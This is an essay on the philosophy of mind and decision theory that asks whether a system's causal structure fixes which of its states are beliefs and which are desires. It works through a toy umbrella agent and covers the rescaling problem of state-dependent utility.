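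In experiments on Pythia, Sutter and colleagues (2025) tested a translation on sentences whose names had not appeared in the translation's training data. Its accuracy was low, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues report that variables found with linear translations help to predict how language models will handle new versions of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

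This is good advice for anyone who has observed only part of what a system does. But the theorem covers every input in a countable set, so for any wider range of sentences there is another translation that works for all of them. The low accuracy shows that such a translation is hard to find from a sample, not that none exists. Our question also assumes that we know everything a brain would do, including how it would learn. Two descriptions that match all of this make the same predictions, so a failed prediction can't help us choose between them. We might still prefer the shorter or more useful one. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that good explanations depend on the aims and limitations of the people who use them.

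### Structure that belongs to the system

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, look for computational structure that a system has whether or not anyone interprets it. Their subject is consciousness, but their two criteria apply more widely. The structure must stay the same when we rename the system's variables. It must also consist of variables that constrain one another, which would show in how they respond to interventions.

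A companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, makes this precise. It defines two states as the same if every admissible intervention, followed by every admissible measurement, would give the same result. The paper's grouping of states by future outputs, which couldn't distinguish the umbrella agent from the switch, is a special case of this definition. The full definition also allows measurements of inner parts. Different contents of register A therefore stay distinct after the agent has seen clouds, and the switch has no part that responds to interventions as register A does.

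The paper's example is a machine with registers x and y and an input u. At each step, x takes y's old value, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of u and the old x was 1. The machine outputs x. An "unfolded" circuit gives the same outputs for inputs up to a chosen length, but it has a separate x and y for each step. To hold y at 1 throughout a run, we intervene on one part of the original machine, but on a different part for each step in the unfolded circuit. The interventions don't correspond one to one, so the paper concludes that the two machines have different structures.

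That conclusion depends on treating an intervention on a single part as basic. If a coordinated set of changes can also count as one intervention, as it does in a translation, the difference largely disappears. The paper allows only "admissible" interventions, which belong to the system's physical organisation. It also requires that physical processes support the transitions between states, and that the present state, the input and the intervention together determine the next state. These causal requirements are enough to exclude Putnam's rock. But the paper allows a basic unit to be a mixture of several hardware variables and leaves open which set of units is right, and linear translations rely on this freedom.

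Ma and Kanai accept that names for states depend on an observer, and that scientists have to choose a system's boundary, the variables that describe it and the interventions to consider. The system's own causal structure can fix the right level of detail only after scientists have made these choices and a theory has supplied a measure for comparing levels. The right level might be the one at which knowing the intervention gives the most information about the next state.

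Ma and Kanai reply that these choices are not arbitrary in the way that names are, because experiments can refute them. If a set of variables predicts an effect that an intervention fails to produce, it is wrong about the system. But experiments can't help us choose between the three-gate circuit and the rewired one. Each is an exact translation of the other, so any experiment that confirms one also confirms the other once we translate the interventions. Ma and Kanai accept that the data don't determine a unique set of variables. On their account, we have to use a theoretical preference to choose among the descriptions that pass the causal tests.

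## What makes a component a belief or a desire

Suppose we pick one of the descriptions that pass the causal tests, using whatever theoretical grounds seem best. We then know a brain's variables, the rule that governs each one, and the result of every intervention. To say what the person believes or wants, we still have to match some of these variables to attitudes, such as believing that it will rain or wanting to stay dry.

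### Two maps

Getting from a brain to its beliefs and desires takes two maps. The implementation mapping, f, takes physical states to states of an automaton. The labelling, g, takes parts of the automaton to attitudes:

physical states → (f) → states of an automaton → (g) → beliefs, desires and a planner

Counterfactual support, distinct regions and limits on translations all restrict f. They exclude rocks and scratched strips, but they don't refer to beliefs or desires, so they don't restrict g.

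Chalmers leaves g out deliberately. Computations, he writes, "are specified syntactically, not semantically", that is, by their form and not by what their states mean. He hopes to use computation as a foundation for the study of the mind, and a definition of implementation that relied on meaning would be of little use there, because meaning is so poorly understood that it needs a foundation itself. He also notes that a Turing machine with randomly chosen rules may have no sensible interpretation, but we still need to be able to say what it would take to build one. He expects meaning, like computation, to come from causation, with neither defined in terms of the other.

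Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats finding g as a research programme of its own. The task is to work out an AI system's attitudes from its algorithm, computational states and surroundings. This matters for safety because a system that represents an earthquake or a war may believe that it has happened or have it as a goal. Chalmers thinks the task requires a theory of what gives mental states their contents, and that nobody has a theory that is close to complete.

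Keeping the maps apart also helps locate a disagreement about counterfactuals. In *Physical Instantiation and the Propositional Attitudes*, Schweizer (2012) argues that a device can perform a computation on a single run, whatever it would have done with other inputs. But he requires counterfactual support for beliefs. Someone who believes that snow is white must be disposed to answer "no" if asked whether snow is green, and "white" if asked what colour it is. For Schweizer, this requirement comes from what a belief is, not what a computation is, so it restricts g even if it doesn't restrict f.

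### Defining attitudes by their causal roles

A functionalist has a strong reply to the two-map argument. If a belief is whatever state has certain causes and effects, then a complete description of causes and effects already determines which states are beliefs. We would still need g, but the causes and effects would determine it, rather than our choice.

Chalmers bases this reply on causal topology, the pattern of interaction among a system's parts regardless of what they are made of. Most properties depend on more than this pattern. An aeroplane on the ground isn't flying, even if its parts interact as they did in the air. But Chalmers argues that if we replaced a person's neurons with silicon chips doing the same jobs, the person would keep the same beliefs. A sufficiently detailed CSA captures a brain's causal topology completely. Any system that implements that CSA would therefore share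 the brain's beliefs and desires, apart from whatever the surroundings contribute.

Chalmers relies here on a method of definition that the philosopher David Lewis developed. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduces it with a detective reconstructing a country-house murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and Z received a lead pipe from X in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, but they can understand the story because it describes three roles. If they discover that Plum, Peacock and Mustard fill these roles, and that no other three people do, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

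We can write the whole story as one long sentence, T[X, Y, Z]. Replacing the names with variables gives what philosophers call its Ramsey sentence:

∃x ∃y ∃z T[x, y, z]

This means that there are three people who fit the story, and it contains no unexplained names. Lewis then defines X, Y and Z together as the first, second and third members of the only triple that fits.

For mental states, the story consists of platitudes about how these states interact with stimuli, with bodily responses and with one another. We replace every mental term with a variable but keep the words for stimuli and responses, which we already understand. A few of the platitudes may be false, as long as most are true. Neuroscientists can then look for the states that fill the roles these platitudes describe. If pain is the state with role R, and a certain neural state has role R, then that neural state is pain. Lewis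 stresses that we deduce this identity rather than adopt it to make our theories simpler.

A very short theory of the umbrella agent has two clauses:

1. Register x changes when the sensor detects dark clouds, and register y does not.
2. The comparator multiplies the entries in x by the matching entries in y, adds the products for each action, and picks the action with the larger total.

If we define the agent's beliefs as x and its desires as y, only one assignment satisfies both clauses, with register A holding the beliefs and register B the desires. The functionalist therefore seems to have labelled the registers using the circuits alone.

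The method works only if the solution is unique. Lewis thinks that if Green, White and Scarlet fitted the detective's story as well as Plum, Peacock and Mustard did, we should say that "X" names nobody, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. We get the same problem if we drop the first clause from our theory of the umbrella agent. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so A and B can swap roles. B has more entries than A, but we have no platitude about how many entries desires need.

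### Exchanging the names

Armstrong, who wrote the *Occam's razor* paper with Mindermann, distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent:

- Black-box knowledge covers the agent's behaviour in every possible situation, which is its policy.
- White-box knowledge also covers the internal algorithm, including its modules and the connections between them.
- Structured white-box knowledge adds labels that explain what the modules are, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

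Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone doesn't determine the algorithm. Armstrong argues that, similarly, the algorithm (the second level) doesn't determine which of its parts are beliefs and which are preferences (the third). In his example, observations feed into two modules, and both modules feed into an action selector. If we erase the labels, the arrows don't show which module was "beliefs" and which was "preferences", because swapping the two names leaves the arrows unchanged. We can even redraw the boundaries so that both modules shrink to wires and the action selector takes up the rest of the agent.

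It might seem that an exchange of names would leave us with a bizarre agent, but it needn't. Take the umbrella agent without its sensor and updating circuit:

| Part | Ordinary reading | Exchanged reading |
|---|---|---|
| Register A: 0.3, 0.7 | How confident the agent is of rain and of a dry day | How much the agent cares about protection and about convenience |
| Register B, "take" row: 6, 4 | How much it wants to have the umbrella in the rain and on a dry day | How protective and how convenient it believes taking the umbrella is |
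| Register B, "leave" row: 0, 8 | How much it wants to be without the umbrella in the rain and on a dry day | How protective and how convenient it believes leaving the umbrella is |
| Comparator | Calculates expected utility | Calculates a weighted score |

On the exchanged reading, the agent believes that leaving the umbrella at home gives no protection but is very convenient, and it cares more about convenience. It therefore leaves the umbrella, and the totals are again 4.6 and 5.6. People often choose a washing machine or a flat this way, scoring each option on several features and weighting the features by importance. Both readings describe a sensible agent with a rational planner.

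Once we reconnect the sensor, dark clouds raise the first entry in A and lower the second, while B stays the same. On the ordinary reading, the agent has learned something about the weather, whereas on the exchanged reading, the sight of clouds has made it care more about protection without teaching it anything. The circuit makes this change by Bayes' rule, which also favours the ordinary reading. Bayes' rule is the correct way to revise probabilities, but there is no obvious reason why an agent's concerns should follow it.

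The added causal fact is that A responds to evidence and B does not. This is a fact about the automaton, and an engineer can confirm it by tripping the sensor. But it rules out the exchange only if we also assume that beliefs respond to evidence more than desires do. Armstrong calls such premises structural assumptions, and gives the example that preferences should change much more slowly than beliefs. He allows preferences to change, because human ones do. The smell of bread can make a person want to eat, and someone defending the exchanged reading could say that clouds affect the umbrella agent's desires in a similar way. That would be a poor account of this agent, because its only sensor would never change its beliefs. In a brain, experience alters both beliefs and desires, so the two may differ only in how much they respond to evidence.

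Kriegel (2013), in *Entertaining as a Propositional Attitude*, raises the possibility that we could exchange beliefs and desires even in a complete mind. Perhaps believing something is related to perceiving it just as desiring to do something is related to trying to do it. If the half of the mind concerned with knowledge and the half concerned with action were perfectly symmetrical, we could exchange them without changing any of the relations between mental states. Kriegel connects this worry with Newman's objection to Russell. He answers that we know belief and desire from experience. Believing involves an orientation towards what is true, and desiring an orientation towards what is good, and he thinks we can feel the difference.

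This may be how people tell their own beliefs from their own desires, but it doesn't help someone who has only a description of a brain's causal structure. A functionalist can answer Kriegel's worry more directly. Perceiving causes beliefs, whereas desires cause trying, so the causation runs in different directions. Lewis also holds fixed the meanings of the words for stimuli and responses, so to swap beliefs and desires we would have to treat light entering the eyes as a response and an arm movement as a stimulus.

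### Direction of fit

Philosophers call the contrast between A and B a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs should fit the world, while desires lead people to make the world fit them. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, recall an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops with a list, and a detective following him writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his own list, he has made a mistake in the shop, but if they don't match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. The shopper's list is like a desire, and the detective's is like a belief.

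Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, replaced this metaphor with a claim about dispositions. In the version Sobel and Copp quote, from a later book, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not p. A desire that p tends to last through the same perception and disposes the person to bring p about. For example, someone who believes the window is shut will tend to lose this belief on seeing it open. Someone who wants it shut will go on wanting that and tend to get up and shut it.

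Smith's account fits the umbrella agent well. At first, the agent considers a dry day more likely than not. After dark clouds appear, it considers rain more likely, so its belief that the day will be dry disappears. The 8 in register B, for being out on a dry day without the umbrella, stays and still affects the agent's choices.

Sobel and Copp object that Smith has to explain what the perception is. If perceiving that the road is wet includes believing that it is wet, Smith has used belief to define belief. If the perception is only an appearance, which the person may or may not trust, the account gives the wrong answers. For example, an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles ahead on a hot day knows about this illusion and has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry.

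They add several cases in which beliefs or desires have the wrong dispositions:

- Fred sees enormous black clouds and admits that it looks like rain, but he remains sure that it won't rain.
- Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would tend to change his mind.
- Sue wants the 49ers, an American football team, to win. But she tends to switch teams when hers starts losing, so the perception that they are losing drives out her desire.

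Smith's test would seem to imply that Fred and Jim don't believe these things and that Sue doesn't want her team to win.

One possible repair is to require that the person treat the perception as evidence against p. Sobel and Copp reply that treating something as evidence is itself a belief, so the account is circular again. Another repair is to allow any state with the content that not p, and to say that only beliefs tend to disappear when such a state arises. This fails because minds contain more than beliefs and desires. A new desire not to visit Paris may end an intention to go, and a settled contentment with never having seen Paris may end the desire to see it.

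Some philosophers have tried to define direction of fit by what beliefs and desires ought to do, instead of what they tend to do. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) takes this approach after repeating a standard objection to Smith. Sobel and Copp had already argued against it. In their view, evidence ought to change a belief because of the kind of state a belief is, so the norm can't be what makes it a belief. If they are wrong and norms distinguish beliefs from desires, a complete list of a brain's causes and effects would leave out part of the distinction.

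The charge of circularity is less damaging to Lewis's method than to Smith's formula. Lewis replaces "belief", "desire", "perception" and every other mental term with variables at the same time, so a platitude about belief may mention perception, or even other beliefs. The method can also accommodate Fred and Sue, because it needs only most of the platitudes to be true. Sobel and Copp themselves leave room for a functionalism that gives beliefs and desires many roles, including different roles in reasoning.

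But this solution makes it harder to start labelling a brain. The umbrella agent can't distrust its sensor, so every signal from the sensor changes register A. People can distrust their senses, and whether a signal changes a belief depends on what else they believe. We therefore can't find the beliefs first by watching which states respond to evidence, and then use them to find the desires. We have to assign all the labels at once and hope that only one assignment works.

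A broad definition of desire can also make it too easy to label a component a desire. Hopes and wishes seem to have the same direction of fit as desires, and according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith responds by using the wider term "pro-attitude" for all of these states. According to the same notes, if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, it is trivially true that people always act on desires. For the same reason, we can't identify register B as the agent's desires merely because it affects what the agent does, since register A and the comparator do too.

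### Preferences that belong to no single part

So far, we have assumed that some component holds the agent's desires. But an agent's preferences may depend on many of its parts without any part calculating them. If its parts have the settings a, b, c and d, its preferences might be f(a, b, c, d), where only an observer ever works out f. Since f goes from settings to preferences, it belongs to the labelling and not to the implementation mapping.

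We can build an umbrella agent of this kind by keeping register A and its updating circuit and replacing register B and the comparator with an amplifier and a switch. The amplifier multiplies the rain entry by 1.25, and the switch makes the agent take the umbrella if the result is above 0.5. Since 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4, the new agent takes the umbrella whenever its rain entry is above 0.4, just as the old one did.

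The new agent has no list of outcomes and no number for how good each would be. But if we assume that it chooses rationally, we can still calculate the relative strength of its preferences. At a rain entry of 0.4, the agent is indifferent, so 0.4 times the benefit of having the umbrella in the rain must equal 0.6 times the loss from carrying it on a dry day, which makes the benefit 1.5 times the loss. The ratio was the same in the original agent, where the benefit was 6 − 0 = 6 and the loss was 8 − 4 = 4. In the new agent, the ratio depends on the amplifier and the switch together. If we turn the amplifier down to 1, the ratio falls to 1, and if we then lower the switch's threshold to 0.4, it goes back to 1.5.

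Some theories of the mind would avoid this difficulty. As Schweizer explains, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that people think in an internal language. On this theory, a person who wants to stay dry has an inner sentence with that content, and that sentence may turn out to be a particular configuration of neurons. The brain would then contain a separate item for each such desire. If Fodor is wrong, a neuroscientist searching for the part of the brain that contains a person's preferences may be looking for something that doesn't exist.

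The person might still have preferences. Chalmers argues that a system can have beliefs and desires even if its architecture isn't built around them, and that they would still help explain what it does. Lewis's definition also allows this, because any sort of state can fill a causal role, including a joint state of an amplifier and a switch.

If an observer can supply the function, we need some limit on which functions count. With a complicated enough translation, an observer can find almost any algorithm in a neural network, and with a complicated enough f, they could find almost any preference in a brain. Our ratio of 1.5 is a simple and useful summary of how the new agent chooses, but we obtained it by assuming that the agent is rational. A different assumption about its planner would have given a different ratio from the same two settings.

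### What the beliefs are about

When an agent has separate parts for beliefs and desires, causal role can often show which is which. It is much less clear that causal role can determine their contents. Lewis treats belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers. If register A holds beliefs, it stands in this relation to some propositions, but we still need to know which ones.

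Chalmers notes that most theories of content rely on information, use, or both. On an informational theory, a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with. For example, certain neurons represent edges because edges make them fire. On a theory based on use, a state's content depends on what it leads the system to do. Chalmers describes an experiment on a neural network that had learned to play Othello. Experimenters trained a classifier to read from the network's activity whether a given square held a black or a white tile. When they changed the activity from the pattern for black to the pattern for white, the network made moves that suited a white tile on that square. The activity had the same content by both standards, which is fairly good evidence that the network represents the board.

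Neither principle seems to be enough in general. Chalmers reports that information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and that use often leaves several contents possible. Many philosophers also hold that content depends on a person's surroundings. Suppose the umbrella agent had always lived in a town beneath a volcano, where dark clouds bring falling ash as often as they bring rain in its actual home. Its circuits and numbers would be the same, but its first entry would presumably be about ash. Chalmers suggests that we can avoid some of these cases by describing contents in a way that doesn't depend on the surroundings. The entry might then be about whatever tends to fall from dark clouds.

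Even in one town, several contents may fit. Suppose other people all carry umbrellas when it rains and never on dry days. The first entry in A then carries as much information about other people's umbrellas as about rain. The agent may expect rain and want to stay dry, or it may expect to see umbrellas and want to look like everybody else. In both cases, register A holds its beliefs and register B its desires, with the same numbers in each.

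## Trading beliefs against desires

Two interpreters can agree that register A holds the umbrella agent's beliefs about rain and register B its desires, and still disagree about how confident the agent is and how much it cares. The agent's choices depend only on the combination of the two. At first, it leaves the umbrella at home because the expected loss from carrying it on a dry day (0.7 × 4 = 2.8) is greater than the expected benefit of having it in the rain (0.3 × 6 = 1.8). An agent that thought rain more likely but minded it less could make the same choice.

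### Rescaling each state

Let p(s) be the agent's probability for a state s, and u(a, s) the utility of action a in that state. We pick any positive factor k(s) for each state. We multiply the state's probability by this factor, divide by the total so that the probabilities again sum to 1, and divide the state's utilities by the same factor:

p′(s) = k(s)p(s) / K, where K = Σ k(t)p(t)

u′(a, s) = u(a, s) / k(s)

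When we calculate an expected utility, the factors cancel:

Σ p′(s)u′(a, s) = (1/K) Σ p(s)u(a, s)

K is positive and the same for every action, so every action keeps its place in the ranking.

For the umbrella agent, we can use a factor of 2 for rain and 1 for dry. Initially, K is 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7 = 1.3, so the new probability of rain is (2 × 0.3) ÷ 1.3, or about 0.46.

| | Ordinary reading | Rival reading |
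|---|---|---|
| Utility of taking the umbrella: rain, dry | 6, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Utility of leaving it: rain, dry | 0, 8 | 0, 8 |
| Belief in rain at first | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Expected utility at first: take, leave | 4.6, 5.6 | 3.54, 4.31 |
| Belief in rain after dark clouds | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Expected utility after dark clouds: take, leave | 5.125, 3.5 | 3.28, 2.24 |

On both readings, the agent leaves the umbrella at first and takes it after seeing clouds. On the rival reading, the agent is more confident of rain but benefits only half as much from having an umbrella when it rains, so it takes the umbrella only when its belief in rain exceeds 0.57, instead of 0.4.

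Other factors work as well as 2. Baccelli (2019) shows in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that if every state has a nonzero probability, we can replace the agent's probabilities with any other nonzero ones. With a factor of 231 for rain, the agent is 99 per cent sure of rain before it sees any clouds, and it leaves the umbrella behind because it hardly minds getting wet.

### The match survives new evidence

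We might expect the two readings to drift apart as evidence comes in. They never do, as long as both use the same likelihoods. Write L(e|s) for the probability of an observation e in state s. Bayes' rule gives the ordinary agent's new probability:

p(s|e) = L(e|s)p(s) / Σ L(e|t)p(t)

The rival agent applies the same rule to p′. K appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it drops out:

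p′(s|e) = L(e|s)k(s)p(s) / Σ L(e|t)k(t)p(t)

If we now divide the top and bottom by Σ L(e|t)p(t), we get

p′(s|e) = k(s)p(s|e) / Σ k(t)p(t|e)

This is the ordinary agent's new probability, rescaled by the original factors. The rival's utilities haven't changed, so the two agents again rank all actions the same way. The proof works for any observation the agent considers possible, and we can repeat it after each one, so it covers every sequence of such observations.

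The ordinary agent starts with odds of 3 to 7 on rain, and the rival starts with odds of 6 to 7. Dark clouds are three times as likely before rain as on a dry day, so seeing them triples both agents' odds, to 9 to 7 and 18 to 7. The rival's odds remain twice the ordinary agent's however many clouds appear.

The main objection to exchanging the names "belief" and "desire" was that the agent's desires would then follow Bayes' rule, which is puzzling. The rival avoids this objection because, on both the rival and the original reading, the quantities that follow Bayes' rule are beliefs and the desires stay fixed.

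### Reading the rival from the registers

The rival reading also does well on component-wise decoding, because we can find its beliefs from register A alone and its desires from B alone. If the rain entry in A is x, the rival's belief in rain is 2x/(1 + x), so an entry of 0.3 gives a belief of 0.46. To find the rival's desires, we halve the rain entries in B and keep the others. If an agent distinguishes more than two states, we need all of register A to find a single belief, because K depends on all the entries.

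The comparator's totals are more awkward for the rival. We have to divide 4.6 by K to get the rival's expected utility, and K is 1.3 at first and about 1.56 after dark clouds. Suppose an engineer writes 0.5 and 0.5 into A, and 6 and 3.2 into the top row of B. The total for taking the umbrella is again 4.6, but K is now 1.5, so the rival's expected utility is 3.07 instead of 3.54. The rival therefore fails if the totals have to be expected utilities, because the same total can correspond to different expected utilities depending on what is in register A.

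A defender of the rival can reply that the totals are only decision scores. The comparator only determines which is larger, so any positive multiple of the expected utilities would do. Alternatively, the defender can stop requiring that degrees of belief sum to 1. The rival's beliefs are then 0.6 and 0.7, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.6, so the rival assigns every total in the comparator its ordinary value. But the rival then doesn't explain why the updating circuit makes the entries in A sum to 1, which makes sense if they are probabilities.

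The meaning of the totals matters more if something else in the agent uses them. After a second sighting of dark clouds, the ordinary agent's expected utility for taking the umbrella rises from 5.125 to 5.59, while the rival's falls from 3.28 to 3.11. This is because the ordinary agent, umbrella in hand, prefers rain (6) to a dry day (4), whereas the rival prefers a dry day (4) to rain (3). Suppose the agent had a further circuit that fired whenever the total went up, as dopamine neurons fire when things go better than expected. The ordinary reading would explain the firing as a response to good news. On the rival reading, the circuit would be tracking a score that can rise as the agent's prospects get worse. That description is coherent, but the circuit would give us a reason to prefer the ordinary reading that the agent's choices don't.

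The rival also depends on register B having separate entries for rain and dry. An agent that bets on the weather might instead store one number for winning a prize and one for winning nothing, with a comparator that uses both numbers in all weathers. The rival requires the gap between winning and losing to be half as large in rain. But if we read each register on its own, there is only one gap, so we can't rescale it for rain alone without also changing the planner. Sharing just one number would be a weaker obstacle, because adding a constant to every utility for rain changes no choice and can make the shared number the same in rain and dry. Whether a brain stores the value of an outcome once or separately for each circumstance is an empirical question, and the answer could exclude some rivals.

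### Mr Smith's bets

Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the rival's utilities depend on the state as well as on what the agent gets. It threatens a result that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage listed conditions on a person's preferences under which we can represent the person as maximising expected utility, with a single probability for each event, so his theorem seemed to show that a person's bets reveal their beliefs.

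The economist Robert Aumann sent Savage a counterexample in a letter. In the version in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015), Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants his expert opinion of her chances, and asks a decision theorist to work it out from his bets. Suppose he thinks the chances are even, but would enjoy money only half as much if she died. He will then bet as though success were twice as likely as failure, and the theorist will report that he puts her chances at two-thirds. If nothing would matter to him after her death, the theorist will report that he considers her death impossible.

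In both cases, Mr Smith's preferences satisfy all of Savage's conditions, so the theorist sees no sign of a problem. Other reactions can be detected. For instance, if his wife's death would make Mr Smith more cautious with money, the events he seems to consider more likely would vary with the size of the stakes, which violates one of the conditions.

Baccelli also recounts an example that doesn't involve grief, from a 1990 article by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane. Suppose there are two currencies, crowns and marks. If a certain event happens, a crown will be worth one mark, and otherwise it will be worth half a mark. Someone is indifferent between winning a crown if the event happens and winning a crown if it doesn't. If we assume that a crown is equally valuable to this person either way, the event has a probability of a half. If we assume this about a mark instead,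 the person is indifferent between one mark if the event happens and half a mark if it doesn't, so the probability is a third. The probability we infer from the same preferences therefore depends on which currency we assume has a constant value to the person.

### Factors that depend on the outcome

Another transformation comes from the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which agents assign probabilities and utilities to propositions, including propositions about what they themselves will do. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, discusses how far preferences determine the two functions in this theory. They leave room for what are now called the Jeffrey–Bolker transformations:

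P′(X) = P(X)(cU(X) + d)

U′(X) = (aU(X) + b) / (cU(X) + d)

Here ad − bc must be positive, and so must cU(X) + d for every proposition X that has a utility. For a proposition that is certain, cU(X) + d must equal 1. P′ behaves like a probability because it is a weighted sum of P and the product of P and U, both of which add up over mutually exclusive cases. U′ ranks propositions the same way as U because it increases whenever U does. If c is 0, only the scale of the utilities changes. If c is positive, propositions with higher utility have their probabilities multiplied by a larger factor.

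Suppose the umbrella agent considers itself equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it. The average utility is then 5.1, and we can set a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.1 and d = 0.49. The agent still prefers to leave the umbrella at home, by 5.33 to 4.84. But its belief in rain is now 0.34 if it takes the umbrella and 0.14 if it leaves it, so it has become a wishful thinker that treats leaving the umbrella behind as a sign of good weather.

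The umbrella agent's registers are enough to rule out this reading. Under it, if an engineer wrote new utilities into B, we would have to attribute new beliefs about rain to the agent, although nothing in A had changed. The transformed beliefs depend on both registers, so they fail component-wise decoding. The rescaling by states passes because its factors don't depend on the utilities.

### Preferences written as probabilities

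Active inference, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes desires in terms of beliefs. An agent has a model of the world and acts to bring about the observations it expects, in a special sense, to make. *Active inference* (2019), which compares the theory with reinforcement learning, explains that prior beliefs about preferred outcomes replace a reward function. It adds that we could interpret a reward as the logarithm of such a prior, or vice versa.

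We can convert register B's utilities into probabilities by raising e to the power of each utility and dividing by the total. Being out on a dry day with free hands then gets a probability of about 0.87, and having the umbrella in the rain gets about 0.12. The logarithms of these probabilities are the original utilities minus 8.14, and subtracting a constant from every utility doesn't affect any choice. Agents in active inference also seek out information, which can affect what they do, but treating preferences as probabilities needn't change their behavior.

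The agent now has two probability distributions, but they have different roles. One gives dry weather a probability of 0.7 and changes when clouds appear, while the other gives a dry day with free hands a probability of 0.87 and stays the same. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on describing agency in AI systems, argues that the theory therefore preserves the traditional division, with desires encoded as prior preferences over observations and beliefs as probabilities for hidden states. This seems right, because we can convert B to probabilities and back without looking at A, so writing it that way only changes the notation.

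For the same reason, the notation can't help us choose between the ordinary reading and the rescaled one. The rescaled utilities convert to probabilities just as easily, and give the dry day with free hands a probability of about 0.98. The 2026 paper lists as a strength the clarity of a design in which every variable has a defined role. That clarity helps when somebody has built a system to the design, but in a brain we would first have to find out which distribution represented beliefs and which represented preferences. Looking for a distribution that stays fixed may not be enough to identify the preferences, because *Active inference* (2019) allows agents to learn those too.

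### Requiring utilities that don't vary with the state

The usual way to rule out the rescaling is to assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only on this assumption. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls the assumption a "convention" that the theorem's conditions don't imply. Preferences that satisfy these conditions are equally compatible with utilities that stay constant across states and utilities that vary.

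The assumption is often a sensible rule of thumb. A small sum of money is probably worth about the same to most people whether or not it rains tomorrow. The assumption is much less plausible for Mr Smith, and economists who study insurance routinely drop it because how much people value money may depend on their health.

Requiring utilities to be constant across states doesn't help with the umbrella agent. If the outcomes are having an umbrella and not having one, the first is better in rain and the second on a dry day. No constant utilities could produce that pattern, so the requirement rules out the ordinary reading along with the rival. If we include the weather in the outcome, as in "having an umbrella in the rain", each outcome occurs in only one state, and both readings meet the requirement automatically.

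Savage replied to Aumann in a similar way, suggesting that Mr Smith's prizes be described as "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed". Baccelli objects that the theorem then needs preferences about impossible options, such as one that guarantees the first prize even if the operation fails. Describing the prizes this way also rules out varying utilities by definition, when the question was whether Mr Smith has them.

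### Looking for more revealing choices

More ordinary bets wouldn't settle which reading is correct. Suppose the umbrella agent can also buy tickets that pay one coin if it rains, and that on the ordinary reading each coin has the same utility whether or not it rains. The agent will pay up to 0.3 of a coin for a ticket. On the rival reading, it will pay the same amount, because it is 46 per cent sure of rain but values a coin half as much when it rains.

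Some decision theorists add preferences of another kind. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) requires a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those the person would have under a hypothetical probability distribution. Karni and Mongin point out in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000) that the choice of distribution is arbitrary, so this method doesn't guarantee a unique answer. In 1981, Karni and Schmeidler had first proposed a method that does guarantee one. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) develops that method further, using a second set of preferences about lotteries whose prizes include the state itself.

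For example, Mr Smith might have to compare an even chance of "$100 and she lives" or "$0 and she dies" with another lottery of this kind. The lotteries supply the probabilities, so his answers don't depend on his beliefs and reveal how much he values money in each state. Once we know this, we can divide it out of his ordinary bets to find his beliefs.

Baccelli thinks a complete solution needs something like this, but notes that such preferences aren't choices. Nobody can choose which beliefs to have about an operation. We might learn Mr Smith's hypothetical preferences by asking him, but the umbrella agent has no part that could answer. An engineer can write any probabilities into register A and see what the agent does, but the two readings predict the same action for each setting of A.

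An agent that could influence the weather would reveal more. Suppose a lever raises the chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.5, and the agent already has its umbrella. On the ordinary reading, pulling the lever raises its expected utility from 4.6 to 5, so it pulls. On the rival reading, pulling lowers its expected utility from 3.54 to 3.33, so it doesn't. The rescaling works only if K is the same for every action. Here that requires

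0.3k(rain) + 0.7k(dry) = 0.5k(rain) + 0.5k(dry)

which is true only if the two factors are equal, and equal factors leave the beliefs unchanged.

The economist Jacques Drèze had this idea in 1961. Baccelli proves a general version, in which no rescaled rival remains if the agent's actions can shift the probabilities in as many independent ways as there are states. The proof assumes that the utility of an outcome may depend on the state but not on the action. Otherwise, we could choose new factors for each action, and rescaled rivals would return. Baccelli extends the result to some agents who don't maximise expected utility, such as those who consider several sets of probabilities and judge each action by the least favourable. These agents also use different probabilities for different actions, but what we recover from their choices may mix their beliefs with their dislike of uncertainty.

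This may be the best reply for human beings, because a complete account of a person's brain includes what the person would do if convinced that such a lever worked, even if they never see one. The umbrella agent can't represent a lever, so there is no fact about what it would do if convinced that one worked. The reply also rules out only factors attached to states, not the Jeffrey–Bolker transformations, which allow for actions that change the probabilities. Ruling out both requires a lever, separate registers for beliefs and desires, and the assumption about utilities.

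### Reports and calibration

Mrs Smith could ask her husband what he thinks. Baccelli mentions this approach and explains why economists prefer bets, which are meant to reveal the beliefs a person is ready to act on. But if bets can't separate beliefs from desires, a sincere answer may be better evidence than any number of bets.

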